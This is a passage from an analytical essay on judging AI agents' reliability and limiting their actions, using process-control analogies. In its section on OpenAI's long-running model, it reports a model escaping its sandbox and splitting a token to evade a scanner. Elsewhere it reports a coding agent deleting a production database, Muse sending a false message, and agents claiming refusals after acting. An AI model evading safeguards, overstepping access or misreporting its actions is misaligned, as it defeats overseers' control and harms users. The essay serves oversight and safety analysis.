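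Whether 1% is good enough depends on how much the agent will do. An agent that sends 1,000 payments a day at that rate gets ten wrong every day. However long the clean record is, a failure rate at the upper limit would produce about three failures over the next stretch of the same length. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) summarises a method from Bishop and colleagues, called "confidence bootstrapping", that allows for this. It ties each stage of a driverless car's deployment to a lower bound on the chance of getting through a limited future period without failure. The early periods carry little risk, and safe operation improves the bound for later ones. A crude version for agents would permit 30 more tasks after 300 clean ones before a review. At the upper limit, the chance of a failure during those 30 tasks is about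 26%.

Testing is impractical for very demanding reliability targets. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a control system allowed one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. If 10,000 copies were tested at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion that year. Ladkin and Littlewood cite both papers when they warn that statistics alone rarely justify enough confidence in critical software.

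Few agents need that much reliability. Developers can also run many copies of an agent in parallel, so 30,000 sandbox runs might take a day. It is harder to establish that those runs are independent trials.

### What counts as a separate trial

Two readings taken a few minutes apart from a distillation column provide almost the same evidence, because the feed and the weather have hardly changed. If the ENEOS controller moved its valves every fifteen minutes, as the operators had, it made about 3,400 moves in 35 days. Counting each move as a trial, the formula gives a limit of about 0.1% per move. If each day counts as one trial, the limit is 8% per day. If the weather and feed tend to persist for a week, there were only five trials, and the limit is 45% per week. The right number of trials is a matter of judgement, but a run in January and February cannot support any figure for August.

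Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give several reasons why software failures cluster. Inputs can drift into a region the program handles badly and stay there, or one failure can corrupt the program's internal state and cause the next. An agent could likewise receive a batch of similar requests that it handles badly, or save a false note and keep relying on it.

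Their model has two unknowns, the overall failure rate and the chance that another failure follows a failure. An agent with a 1% failure rate and a 90% chance of failing again after each failure would fail in bursts of ten on average. It would complete 300 tasks without a failure 73% of the time, compared with 5% if its failures were independent. The company would have to test it on about 3,000 tasks to reduce its chance of passing to 5%.

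Salako and Zhao also find that, in some circumstances, a perfect record justifies less confidence than one with a few failures. A plausible reason is that scattered failures are evidence against bursts, whereas a perfect record fits both a reliable system and a bad one that hasn't had its first burst yet. Assuming independence is not always dangerous, since in some of their scenarios it still leads to a cautious claim.

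Copies of an agent share a model, so they share its faults. Suppose an agent always succeeds at 95% of the kinds of task it will meet and always fails at the other 5%. The company tests 20 kinds of task, 100 times each. There is a 36% chance that the 20 include none of the kinds the agent fails at, in which case all 2,000 runs succeed. The formula then gives an upper limit of 0.15% on the failure rate, while the true rate is 5%.

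Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two sources of uncertainty. If a company draws $M$ tasks at random and runs each one $N$ times, the variance of the average success rate $\bar{p}$ is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{p}) = \frac{1}{M}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\rho(1-\rho)]}{N}\right),$$

where $\rho$ is the agent's chance of success on a given task, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over tasks, and $\tau^2$ is how much $\rho$ varies between tasks. More runs shrink only the second term. In the example, that term is already zero because the agent always or never succeeds, so the standard error is about 5 percentage points whether the company runs each task once or a thousand times. Only more tasks can reduce it. Milletarì and Kundu add that no number of attempts will correct a set of tasks that doesn't represent the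 real work.

Shared faults also weaken the case for having one agent check another. If the first agent makes a mistake in 1% of tasks and the second misses 1% of mistakes, multiplying the two rates gives 1 uncaught mistake in 10,000 tasks. This holds only if the checker misses no more than 1% of the mistakes the first agent tends to make, which is doubtful when both run on the same model. Butler and Finelli raised the same objection to combining programs written by separate teams, arguing that no feasible experiment could show that the programs failed independently at the reliability they had in mind. A company could test the two agents together to confirm a rate of 1 in 10,000, but it would need the 30,000 tasks it had hoped to avoid.

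Finally, Ladkin and Littlewood require perfect failure detection for the formula to hold, but a company can count only the failures it notices. If reviewers notice one failure in five, 300 apparently clean tasks support a failure-rate limit of 5% instead of 1%. If they notice only 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that the paid testers of Claude Code rejected, the limit is about 7%.

### Consistency from run to run

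Repeating the same task shows whether the agent's success was luck. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all of them do.

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has the same average success rate as one that always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest. Over eight attempts at a given task, the first agent has a 43% chance of succeeding every time, while the second succeeds every time on 90% of tasks. The second agent is easier to move to the next stage safely, because the company can find out which tasks it fails and keep those for people.

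*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scores this kind of consistency from 0, for an agent that succeeds half the time on every task, to 1, for an agent that either always succeeds or always fails on any given task. The first agent above would score 0.64 and the second 1. The paper's overall reliability score combines consistency with how well an agent copes with faults and rephrased instructions, and how well its stated confidence predicts its success. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, accuracy improved over 24 months of releases, but the overall reliability score barely rose.

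Weighting the score's components equally was a choice, and other weights could show more progress. Rabanser and colleagues also left out deliberate attacks, and their study predates models released in the second half of 2026. They report safety violations separately because an average could hide catastrophic harm by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time.

*DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gives agents analytical tasks with several stages, and 13 of the agents attempted each task three times. On one of the three groups of tasks, 11 of the 13 never got every decision right on all three attempts at a task, and the best agent did so on only 11% of tasks. On another group, GPT-6 Astra had equal scores for pass^3 and pass@3, so whenever it got a task right once, it got it right all three times. Other agents were consistent on one group and inconsistent on another. Three attempts are too few to judge an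 agent's reliability on any single task, but the differences between groups are a reason not to assume that its record on one kind of work will hold for another.

An agent must be much more consistent to complete longer tasks. Evaluators often rate an agent by the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Suppose this length is ten hours and the agent is equally likely to fail in every hour of work. It would then complete 80% of tasks that take a person a little over three hours, and 99% of those that take about nine minutes. Tasks of the same length also vary in difficulty, which tends to widen the gap between the ten-hour figure and the lengths the agent can complete reliably. A company that treats ten hours as the agent's safe limit would see half of its ten-hour tasks fail.

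### Carrying evidence into a wider stage

A wider limit lets the agent take actions it has never taken and reach situations it has never encountered. Its record at the narrow stage is evidence about how it will perform at the next stage only if something links the two stages.

In a plant, engineers can usually predict how the process will behave slightly outside the range they have already tested. Suppose a controller has moved a column's steam flow between 9 and 11 tonnes an hour, and the engineers want to raise the maximum to 12. The model that predicted the column's behaviour at 10.9 also predicts its behaviour at 11.1. The engineers can try 11.1, compare the result with the prediction, and reduce the flow if the prediction was wrong.

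Even this link can break suddenly. Darby and colleagues explain that when a valve is almost fully open or closed, its feedback loop loses control, and the model becomes wrong for every variable that depends on that loop. The plant can therefore behave quite differently in the last bit of its range. But engineers can see the valve's position and have the MPC keep it away from its limits.

Suppose a company wants to let an agent send payments after it has read 10,000 emails without a mistake. Some of the evidence carries over, since the agent will still need to read invoices correctly. But no model predicts its payment errors from its reading errors. The read-only stage could even have hidden the relevant fault. If an email contained a planted instruction to pay a stranger, an agent that would have obeyed it could not do so without access to payments, and the company would have recorded the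 task as error-free.

The company can gather evidence about how the agent handles payments by having it draft them in shadow or advisory mode. The count of successful drafts starts from zero, and 10,000 emails handled without error can't replace the evidence from the first 300 drafts.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much an operating record from one setting should count in a new one. In its example, a driverless car has operated in a city through the winter and will now operate there in summer. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, and 80% confident that the car fails in at most 1 in 10,000 driving situations in each season. The target is at most 1 failure in 1,000 situations. The method uses whichever prior belief consistent with these statements gives the most pessimistic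 result.

On these assumptions, 1,000 clean situations in winter replace only about 120 in summer. With 200 clean summer situations, confidence that the car meets the target is 84%, and adding 1,000 clean winter ones raises it to 90%. Further winter driving adds less and less. Other starting beliefs would give other figures, but in this example winter driving counts for much less than summer driving, even though the car is unchanged and summer is probably easier. A company giving its agent payment rights can't normally claim that the new stage is no more dangerous than the old one, so this method wouldn't let it count any of the agent's earlier record toward the new stage.

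### What resets the count

Milletarì and Kundu's statistics apply to an agent whose model, surrounding software and environment stay fixed. In practice, all of these change. Shajari lists updates to the model, prompt, tools, settings, stored memory and subagents (helper agents that the main agent calls). Some agents rewrite their own prompts and memory while they work, so an agent may have changed by its 3,000th task. Shajari argues that a changed agent should not keep its authority just because it has the same identity.

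If every change resets the count, many companies will never reach the required number of tasks. An agent that does 1,000 tasks a week needs 30 weeks to reach 30,000. If its supplier replaces the model every four months, the count gets to only about 17,000 before it resets.

Shajari proposes re-examining only the evidence that a change could affect. A new tool for booking meeting rooms probably doesn't invalidate an agent's record on refunds, though it might if the agent starts using the tool in unexpected ways. A new model could affect all the evidence, in which case the company could repeat the old tasks in a sandbox. This is quick, but it would reveal only failures that a sandbox can reproduce, and fewer of those if the agent recognises the test.

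The inputs can also change while the agent stays the same. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that future inputs must follow exactly the same distribution as past ones, not just a similar one. Some industrial software stops doing its normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. If that combination never occurred in the operating history but occasionally occurs at the new site, the software will fail there despite a flawless record.

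An attacker can search for inputs that make an agent fail, whereas the weather that disturbs a process plant isn't chosen to defeat its controller. Suppose an agent handles 30,000 ordinary emails correctly, and someone then finds a wording that makes it forward confidential files. That person can send the same message a thousand times, and the failure rate on those messages may be close to 100%. Promotion increases the risk, because an agent that can move money is a more attractive target. A clean record on ordinary inputs is therefore poor evidence that the agent will resist attacks, so a company needs people to try to break it at each new stage.

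### Taking authority back

Weber and Taneja's demotion rule relies mainly on a correction rate, and rates respond slowly. Suppose the limit is 10% of the last 50 tasks, checked after every 50, and a change raises an agent's true failure rate from 1% to 5%. Even if reviewers notice every failure, each check has only a 4% chance of demoting the agent, so it would complete about 1,300 more tasks on average before being demoted. A lower limit would catch the change sooner but demote more good agents by chance, which is often a reasonable tradeoff.

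An agent should lose authority the first time it gets round a block, uses a credential nobody gave it or acts on a system outside its task. Any one of these events shows that an assumption behind the agent's promotion was false. The company should stop the agent and then investigate, without waiting to measure how often such events happen.

How soon a check must happen depends on when the harm becomes permanent. A weekly review may be soon enough for poorly written drafts that nobody has sent, but a check on payments or public posts has to come before the action takes effect.

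### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a withdrawal of this kind. The company had trained a model that could work by itself for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI gave it limited internal use under monitoring. The model then did things that the company's existing tests had not revealed.

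In one case the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's rules asked for submissions on GitHub, and the model followed those. Its sandbox blocked outside access, so it spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one and submitted its work publicly. Earlier models had given up at such barriers. A long clean record with those models would have made the sandbox look secure only because none of them had tried hard enough to test it.

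In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an authentication token. The model then split the token in two, disguised the halves and rejoined them when the program ran, so the scanner never processed the whole token. It wrote in its comments to the user that it was doing this to get past the scanner. OpenAI concluded that checking actions individually was no longer enough, because each step could look acceptable even when the sequence did not.

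OpenAI paused internal access because of incidents like these, without waiting to measure a failure rate. The pause came too late for the contest entry. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other participants had already seen it and used its method, and several later record-setting entries cite it.

Before restoring access, OpenAI turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session until the user reviews it. The company then recreated a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity.

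This evidence is weaker than it may appear. OpenAI had built the safeguards in response to incidents like the ones it replayed, so the test shows little about new kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI doesn't give the number of replays or the share of bad actions caught. The "low severity" rating is also OpenAI's own judgement. In one missed case, the model tried without good reason to get into other employees' computing environments. In another, it ran a command to kill every process it was allowed to kill, which did no harm only because the command timed out.

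In its account of 20 July, OpenAI says it has seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards since it began restoring access several weeks earlier. It doesn't say how many sessions this covers. If there were 300 independent sessions and every failure was noticed, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 1% per session. That limit would apply to employees' tasks under close monitoring. OpenAI returned the model to limited internal use, which needs less evidence than a wider release would.

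## Can an agent's actions be limited in size?

Even a controller with a long clean record may fail, so plants also limit how much harm a failure can do before somebody notices. They give each manipulated variable a range and cap how far it may move in one step. An AI agent's actions are much harder to limit this way, because an email or a shell command has no obvious size.

### The arithmetic of a move limit

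For a valve position $u$, the two constraints are

$$u_{\min} \le u_t \le u_{\max} \qquad\text{and}\qquad |u_t - u_{t-1}| \le \Delta u_{\max},$$

where $u_t$ is the position at step $t$. The range sets how far the valve can ever go, and the move limit sets how quickly it can get there.

Suppose a valve is 50% open and may move by 1% every five minutes. Each 1% eventually shifts a temperature by 0.5°C, and an operator responds to trouble within 20 minutes. If the controller starts moving the valve the wrong way, it can make four moves in that time, which shifts the valve by at most 4% and the temperature by at most about 2°C. If nobody responds, an allowed range of 45% to 55% still limits the valve's travel to 5% and the temperature error to 2.5°C.

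A faulty controller can make at most four moves in 20 minutes, whether the cause is a poor model, a software bug or a hack, provided that the DCS enforces the limit and the controller cannot change it. Engineers can therefore work out this maximum without knowing why the controller failed.

The result depends on some facts about the process. Engineers need to know the gain, because if 1% of valve travel actually shifts the temperature by 1.5°C, the error is 6°C. They also need the process to settle without overshoot, because a temperature that swings 30% past its final value would peak at 2.6°C. The plant test provides estimates of both the gain and the overshoot. The valve must also start in roughly the right position.

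Tank levels are an exception, because a tank doesn't settle at a new level when more liquid flows in than out. If each extra 1% of valve opening raises the level by 0.5 cm a minute, then after 20 minutes and four wrong moves, the level is 25 cm too high and still rising by 2 cm a minute. If the operator then freezes the valve and spends an hour investigating, the level rises another 1.2 metres. The move limit caps the valve's error, but the error in the level keeps growing until someone moves the valve back.

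Many mistakes an agent could make are more like the tank than the temperature. A wrong price on a shop's website loses money with every sale until somebody corrects it, even if the agent changed only one digit.

### Why an agent's actions have no size

The controller in the cooling-plant trials had twelve settings. With ten possible values for each, there would be a trillion combinations, too many for the software to check one by one. But every combination consists of twelve numbers, and engineers know what each number does, so Luo and colleagues could require each adjustable setting to stay between a minimum and a maximum.

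An agent with a shell has no fixed list of possible actions. The 95 printable characters on a keyboard can form about $3.6 \times 10^{39}$ different 20-character strings. Most of them wouldn't run as commands, but nobody has a list of those that would, and some start programs that issue further commands.

An agent's commands also share no common scale. A 2% valve move is twice as large as a 1% move, but an email can't be measured as a multiple of a file edit. Even when an action has a number attached, such as the length of a message, that number is a poor guide to the action's effect.

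### One line that deleted a company's data

The coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The database held the live data PocketOS's customers were using. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the agent deleted the database with a single request to Railway, the company that hosted the data, and the outage lasted 30 hours.

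In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's account of an agent that deleted a database without being told to. The agent was trying to fix an unrelated problem and apparently decided that a deletion would help. It found a Railway access token on the user's computer and used it to send a one-line command whose only detail was a storage volume's identifier. With a different identifier, the same command could have deleted an empty test volume, so a filter that checked only the command's form could not have told the two deletions apart.

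The token gave no warning either. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* quotes the founder, Jeremy Crane, as saying that PocketOS had created it to add and remove web domains and didn't know that it could also delete data. Abdelwahab accepts that Railway's process for creating tokens steered people towards more access than they needed. Railway's web dashboard also held deletions for 48 hours, while the route that the agent used carried them out immediately. (Railway has since changed this, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that it got the data back.)

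A move limit protects a plant because a large error takes many moves, which gives the operator time to step in. At PocketOS a single action did all the damage, so even a limit of one command a day would not have prevented it.

### One permission that covered too much

Meta's Muse shows a different problem, in which the person who grants a permission misjudges what it covers. Muse, announced in September 2026, is a personal agent that can browse websites, send messages and negotiate for its user. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) says it is more proactive and runs longer than a typical chatbot.

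Later that month, Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let Muse sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Muse agreed to a deal and gave the buyer Robb's home address without Robb's knowledge. NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* reconstructs the evening from Robb's screenshots. The buyer reached the building at about 9:15 pm. At 9:27, he received an automatic reply, "Yep I'm here!", although Robb wasn't available. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating.

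Robb first objected that he had never approved the deal or the sharing of his address. After he went through the records with Meta, he added that he had let Muse send automatic messages to buyers when he set up the sale, according to SMARTmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*. He had chosen "Allow Always" instead of one-time permission. The messages followed a template that included the pickup address he had entered himself. He had assumed that Muse would still ask him before it accepted an offer. Meta denied any breach of its privacy controls but promised a clearer permission prompt, Mint reports.

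Most of this comes from Robb's own posts. Mint's *Meta Muse AI shares user's address on marketplace* points out that the screenshots don't show why Muse treated the pickup as approved.

Robb's permission was measured in messages, which are a poor unit because their effects vary so much. A message can answer a question about the keyboard, commit him to a sale, or tell a stranger where he lives. Muse treats spending more strictly. According to PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp*, it shows an Allow or Deny prompt before it buys something through WhatsApp. But the keyboard was listed at CA$15, so even a tight spending limit would not have prevented what went wrong.

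Restricting Muse to fixed wording wouldn't have helped either. The reply "Yep I'm here!" apparently was fixed wording, and it did harm only because it was false at that moment. A setpoint of 78°C may be a bad choice, but it isn't a statement that can become false when the operator leaves the room.

### Limits on money, speed and number

A valve's position is the sum of all its past moves, so engineers can limit the total effect of many small moves by limiting the position. Agents have no equivalent of valve position, so someone has to keep a running total of whatever the company wants to limit.

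Money is the simplest total to limit, and a spending cap is the closest an agent comes to a limit on valve travel. A cap on each payment is not enough. With a cap of $50, an agent that makes 40 payments a day can spend $2,000 a day, or $60,000 in a month. The company therefore also needs a daily or monthly cap, which limits total spending as a valve's range limits how far it can open. If the agent can start ten helper agents, they must all draw on the same total, or the real limit is ten times what the company intended.

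Even a well-designed spending cap counts only payments. It doesn't include the loss if an agent sells stock too cheaply, and it may count a two-year contract as $10 because the first instalment is $10.

Rate limits cap the number of actions in a given time, so the plant arithmetic applies directly. The number of wrong actions is at most the permitted rate multiplied by the time until somebody responds. If an agent may send 10 emails an hour and nobody looks between 5 pm and 9 am, it can send at most 160 bad emails overnight. A company can lower this maximum by slowing the agent or checking more often. But it can't calculate how much harm 160 emails would do, because an email has no fixed effect comparable to the 0.5°C per 1% of valve travel. One email might go to a mailing list with 5,000 people on it.

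Limits on records or recipients deal with that case by counting how many each action affects. For example, software can provisionally change a database, count the affected records, and cancel the change if there are more than ten. This would catch a badly written command that was meant to update one customer's record but would have updated every customer's.

A daily limit wouldn't catch slow damage. With a limit of 100 records a day, an agent could delete or leak a whole table of 10,000 customers in 100 days, and no single day would look unusual. A cap on the total since the last human review would stop this, if the reviewers check what was deleted or leaked. Records also differ in importance. One might hold a customer's telephone number, while another sets the exchange rate for every sale. In Robb's case, Muse had sent his address to only one buyer, who caused all the trouble.

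A company could try to combine these limits into one budget. Each action $a_i$ would have a cost $c(a_i)$, and software would refuse any action that took the total above a budget $B$:

$$\sum_{i} c(a_i) \le B.$$

An agent might have a budget of 100 points a day, with a file edit using 1 point, an email 5, and each dollar spent 1. It could then send 20 emails or spend $100, but not both. This puts very different actions on a common scale, but only because someone has decided that sending an email counts as much as spending five dollars. That may be too high for most emails, but it is far too low for one that contains a home address.

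The formula also assumes that the effects of separate actions add up. This is true of a valve, where two 1% moves have the same effect as one 2% move. For an agent, two actions that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Reading a confidential file changes nothing, and neither does opening a web page. But if the agent puts the file's contents into the web address it opens, it sends them to whoever runs the site.

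### Narrow credentials and classes of action

Narrow credentials limit where an agent can act. Railway offers tokens that cover a whole account, a single workspace (a team's area), or one project. A project token can be restricted further to one environment, such as the test version of a service. If the agent at PocketOS had found only a token for a test environment, its request to delete production data would have failed without any judgement about the command, however badly the agent had misunderstood the task.

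However, a credential doesn't limit the size of an agent's actions within the permitted area. An agent with full access to one project can delete everything in it. Access also tends to accumulate. An employee might give an agent a calendar login in January, a mailbox in March and a customer database in June, each for a good reason, and never revoke any of them. No single grant was large, but together they let the agent collect customers' details and email them to anyone. A company has to review all the credentials together, including any left where the agent could find them, because what the agent can do depends on the combination.

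Another common approach is to sort actions into classes, such as read, write, send, spend and delete, and set the agent's autonomy separately for each. An agent might read and write on its own, ask before it sends or spends, and never delete. This limits the kinds of action an agent can take but not how many, so an agent allowed to write could make a thousand careless writes without breaking the rules.

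The classes also overlap. Replacing a document's contents with a blank page is a write, but it has the same effect as a deletion. When Muse accepted the buyer's offer, it sent a message and also committed Robb to a sale. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) point out in *Can You Undo It?* that even a database command beginning with SELECT, which usually only reads data, may call functions that change something.

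Waghmare and Sufi tested rules of this kind on recordings of an agent at work. One rule required approval roughly whenever the agent was about to write. Another, which they call a session guard, also tracked whether the agent had already read data. Once the agent had, the guard required approval for any action that could send data out, including a visit to a web page, unless the destination was on an approved list. In 29 recorded attacks, Waghmare and Sufi could identify the action that had served the attacker. The session guard would have required approval for that action in all 29, compared with 18 for the simpler rule. Over 1,209 harmless runs, it would have required approval 1,904 times, only nine more than the simpler rule.

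The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds. All 11 additional cases depend on treating web visits as a possible leak. Waghmare and Sufi excluded another 18 successful attacks because they couldn't tie them to one action. The recordings also all come from one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A request for approval stops an attack only if the user refuses, and the paid testers of Claude Code rarely did. Still, the result supports limits that account for what the agent did earlier in a session, since checking each action separately misses combinations of actions.

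### Sorting actions by whether they can be undone

If a company can't assign a size to an action, it might instead ask whether someone could undo it. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev and colleagues count drafting an email or flagging a database entry as reversible, and sending the email or deleting the database as irreversible. A company can therefore make an agent's work safer by splitting an action in two. The agent drafts the email or flags the entry for deletion, and the final step waits for a person's review or a set period.

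In *Revisable by Design* (2026), an action $a$ is reversible if there is another action $a^{-1}$ that exactly cancels it:

$$\operatorname{exec}(a^{-1}) \circ \operatorname{exec}(a) \equiv \text{id},$$

where exec means carrying out the action, $\circ$ means that the action on the right happens first, and id means that the world ends up as it began. The definition concerns the world outside the agent. Software can always cut a sent email out of the agent's own record of the conversation, but the recipient still has it.

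Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have saved the earlier state in full, the agent must be able to restore it by itself, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the changed version. They sort actions into five classes, from R0 for reading to R4 for anything that reveals information to outsiders or that the software doesn't recognise. R1 is for changes that meet all three conditions. R2 is for changes that leave a small difference the user has agreed to accept, such as a fee that a refund doesn't cover.

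They used these classes to label 536 tools that agents can call. The labels are a rather crude scale. Of the 203 tools that do more than read, 115 are in R4, so most tools that change anything get the same label whether they post a comment or publish a company's accounts. The labels are also much more open to dispute than how far a valve is open. Many tools come with their own description of whether they are read-only or destructive, and translating those descriptions into the five classes gave a different label for 118 of 481 tools. Sufi also reviewed ratings, mostly proposed by an AI, for 148 tools. Only 75 matched the original labels, and 67 were higher. The review was not an independent check, so it doesn't show which set was right.

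Sorting actions by reversibility does little to limit the combined effect of many small ones. Someone can in principle undo a sequence of actions by working backwards if each has an exact inverse. But if an agent renames 5,000 files one at a time, its owner has 5,000 steps to retrace, and colleagues may have started using the new names.

### A gate that refuses what it cannot reverse

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, built software that looks for a way to undo each action before the agent takes it. A person first writes down, for every tool that changes something, which other tool reverses it and how completely. An exact reversal can score up to 1. A partial one loses some of its score, for example if the customer would pay a cancellation fee, and an irreversible action scores 0. The software then gives a sequence of undo steps $\pi$ the score of its weakest step $u$:

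$$\phi(\pi) = \min_{u \in \pi} \phi(u).$$

If the score is below 0.80, or if the software finds no complete way back, it refuses the action.

Scoring a sequence of actions by its lowest-scoring step ensures that one irreversible action isn't averaged out by ninety-nine safe ones. But the score then doesn't reflect the total of many small losses. If a $30 cancellation fee lowers a step's score from 1 to 0.9, a sequence of a hundred cancellations also scores 0.9, comfortably above the threshold, even though the fees total $3,000.

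Kang and colleagues tested this on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, with six mostly small language models. The average task score rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. One weaker model's score rose from 0.29 to 0.47 on the airline tasks. The model with the best airline score dropped from 0.66 to 0.54 on those tasks, and from 0.38 to 0.17 in the shop. A plausible reason is that the gate refused legitimate requests in the shop, where customers often ask for things it can't undo, but stopped weak models from making mistaken bookings on the airline tasks. The experiment doesn't establish this. The score also doesn't show how much harm the gate prevented, because it measures whether the agent completed its task.

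The fall in scores points to a difference between agents and plants. A move limit slows a controller but still lets it reach any position within the range, so a good controller eventually gets the valve to 55%. A gate that refuses irreversible actions blocks the refund entirely. Companies will usually need to send such actions to a person instead, which brings back the problem of reviewers who approve nearly everything.

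### Formal measures of side effects

Researchers in reinforcement learning have tried to measure the size of an action without listing every possible harm. Their main idea is that a damaging action takes away options. Someone who breaks a vase can no longer reach any future in which the vase is whole.

Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind turned this into a measure called relative reachability in 2018. It compares the current state $s_t$ with a baseline $s'_t$, the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing:

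$$d(s_t, s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\bigl(0,\; R(s'_t, s) - R(s_t, s)\bigr).$$

Here $S$ is the set of all possible states, $|S|$ is the number of states, and $R(x, s)$ is how easily the agent can get from $x$ to $s$. If the fastest way there takes $N$ steps, then $R = \gamma^N$, where $\gamma$ is slightly less than 1. If the agent can never get there, $R = 0$. The agent's reward goes down in proportion to $d$.

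For example, a computer with two files has four possible states, because each file either exists or doesn't. Let $\gamma = 0.9$, and let both files exist in the baseline. If the agent permanently deletes one, it can no longer reach the state with both files, which had a reachability of 1, or the state with only the deleted file, which had a reachability of 0.9. The penalty is $(1 + 0.9)/4$, or about 0.48. If the agent moves the file to a recycle bin instead, it can still reach both states, but each takes one more step than before. Their reachabilities fall to 0.9 and 0.81, and the penalty is $(0.1 + 0.09)/4$, or about 0.05. The measure correctly gives permanent deletion a penalty ten times as large.

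Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli published in 2020, asks how an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals:

$$\text{penalty}(s,a) = \lambda\,\frac{\sum_{i} \bigl|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\bigr|}{\sum_{i} Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

$Q_i(s,a)$ measures how well the agent could achieve an extra goal $i$ after taking action $a$, $\varnothing$ means doing nothing, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the extra goals for an agent on a company's server are producing a sales report, finding an old order and freeing storage space. If the agent does nothing, it could score 10 on each. After deleting the order database, it could score 2, 0 and 15. The changes are 8, 10 and 5, so with $\lambda = 1$ the penalty is 23/30, or about 0.77.

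Because this measure uses the absolute value, it counts gains as well as losses. An agent that picks up a powerful access token becomes better able to achieve many other goals, so the measure could penalise it for taking the token, before it deleted anything. Relative reachability counts only losses, so it would not penalise the agent for taking the token.

Both measures have reduced side effects in small simulated worlds where researchers know the rules. Turner and colleagues later got good results using just one randomly generated extra goal in SafeLife, a larger game built on Conway's Game of Life.

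A company couldn't calculate either formula exactly for an open-ended agent, because nobody can list all the possible states of the company's computers, let alone its customers' computers. It would have to predict what the agent could do after each possible action. Plant engineers learn this link between action and effect from a plant test, but agents' developers don't have it.

Better predictions wouldn't show which options matter. Relative reachability, in this basic form, gives every state the same weight, so losing a temporary log could be penalized as heavily as losing a customer's medical history. Attainable utility preservation depends on which extra goals the designers choose. Designers could add weights, but they would then have to identify the important harms in advance, which the measures were supposed to make unnecessary.

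The choice of baseline can also cause problems. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent whose job is to take a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so after collecting its reward, the agent can put the vase back on the belt to bring the world closer to the baseline. Attainable utility preservation avoids this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. But doing nothing isn't neutral for an agent handling a customer-service queue, because customers are waiting.

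Both measures are based on what the agent can still do, and this is the most relevant objection to them for software agents. After Muse gave away Robb's address, it could still do almost everything it could do before. Relative reachability would count the disclosure only if the list of states included what the buyer knew. Much of the harm an agent can do with messages leaves its own options intact, so a measure based on those options would be close to zero.

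### Can agents judge this for themselves?

A company could skip the formulas and ask a language model whether an action is too large or too hard to undo. The tests published in 2026 give only indirect evidence of how well this would work.

*AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether agents refrain from acting when they should. It checks which tool calls an agent made and separately has a language model judge the agent's final message. Using both checks exposed a failure that either alone could have missed. In this failure, an agent takes an irreversible action and then claims to have refused. Such an agent can evidently describe the right decision, but only after acting. A company that read only the final messages would think the agent had been careful.

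Kang and colleagues compared their gate with an adapted version of another system, in which a language model criticises the agent's proposed action. The gate had better task scores for the airline with all six models, but the critic did better in 10 of 12 cases for the shop and the telecoms company. These scores don't show whether a system judged reversibility well or was generally reluctant to act.

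Waghmare and Sufi describe a case where an AI recommended R0, the class for reading, for a tool that searches a web page, having missed an option that lets the tool write its results to a file. A model that judges a tool mainly by its name will make this kind of mistake, and the option may matter in only one call out of a thousand.

### Language models at the setpoint

The alternative is to give an agent only actions that already have a size, such as the two target compositions that Rosenthal's language model proposes for a simulated column. A limiter caps how fast those targets can change, so the calculation used for plants applies again. If the limiter allowed each target to move by 0.1 percentage points every five minutes, a faulty model could move each one by only 0.4 points in 20 minutes. The same limit would hold whether the cause was a bad guess or a planted instruction, because the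 model could output only two numbers.

An action within the size limit can still be wrong, so some systems, including Vyas and Mercangöz's, also check each proposal before it reaches the plant. The check can be a set of rules or a simulation. Rules are quick and predictable. They stop a steam setpoint that is too high, but they would pass one that is within limits and wrong for the present fault. A simulator can catch this by predicting whether the plant would trip, but only if the simulator includes the fault. If a condenser has lost half its cooling and the simulator models it as clean, a dangerous proposal may look safe.

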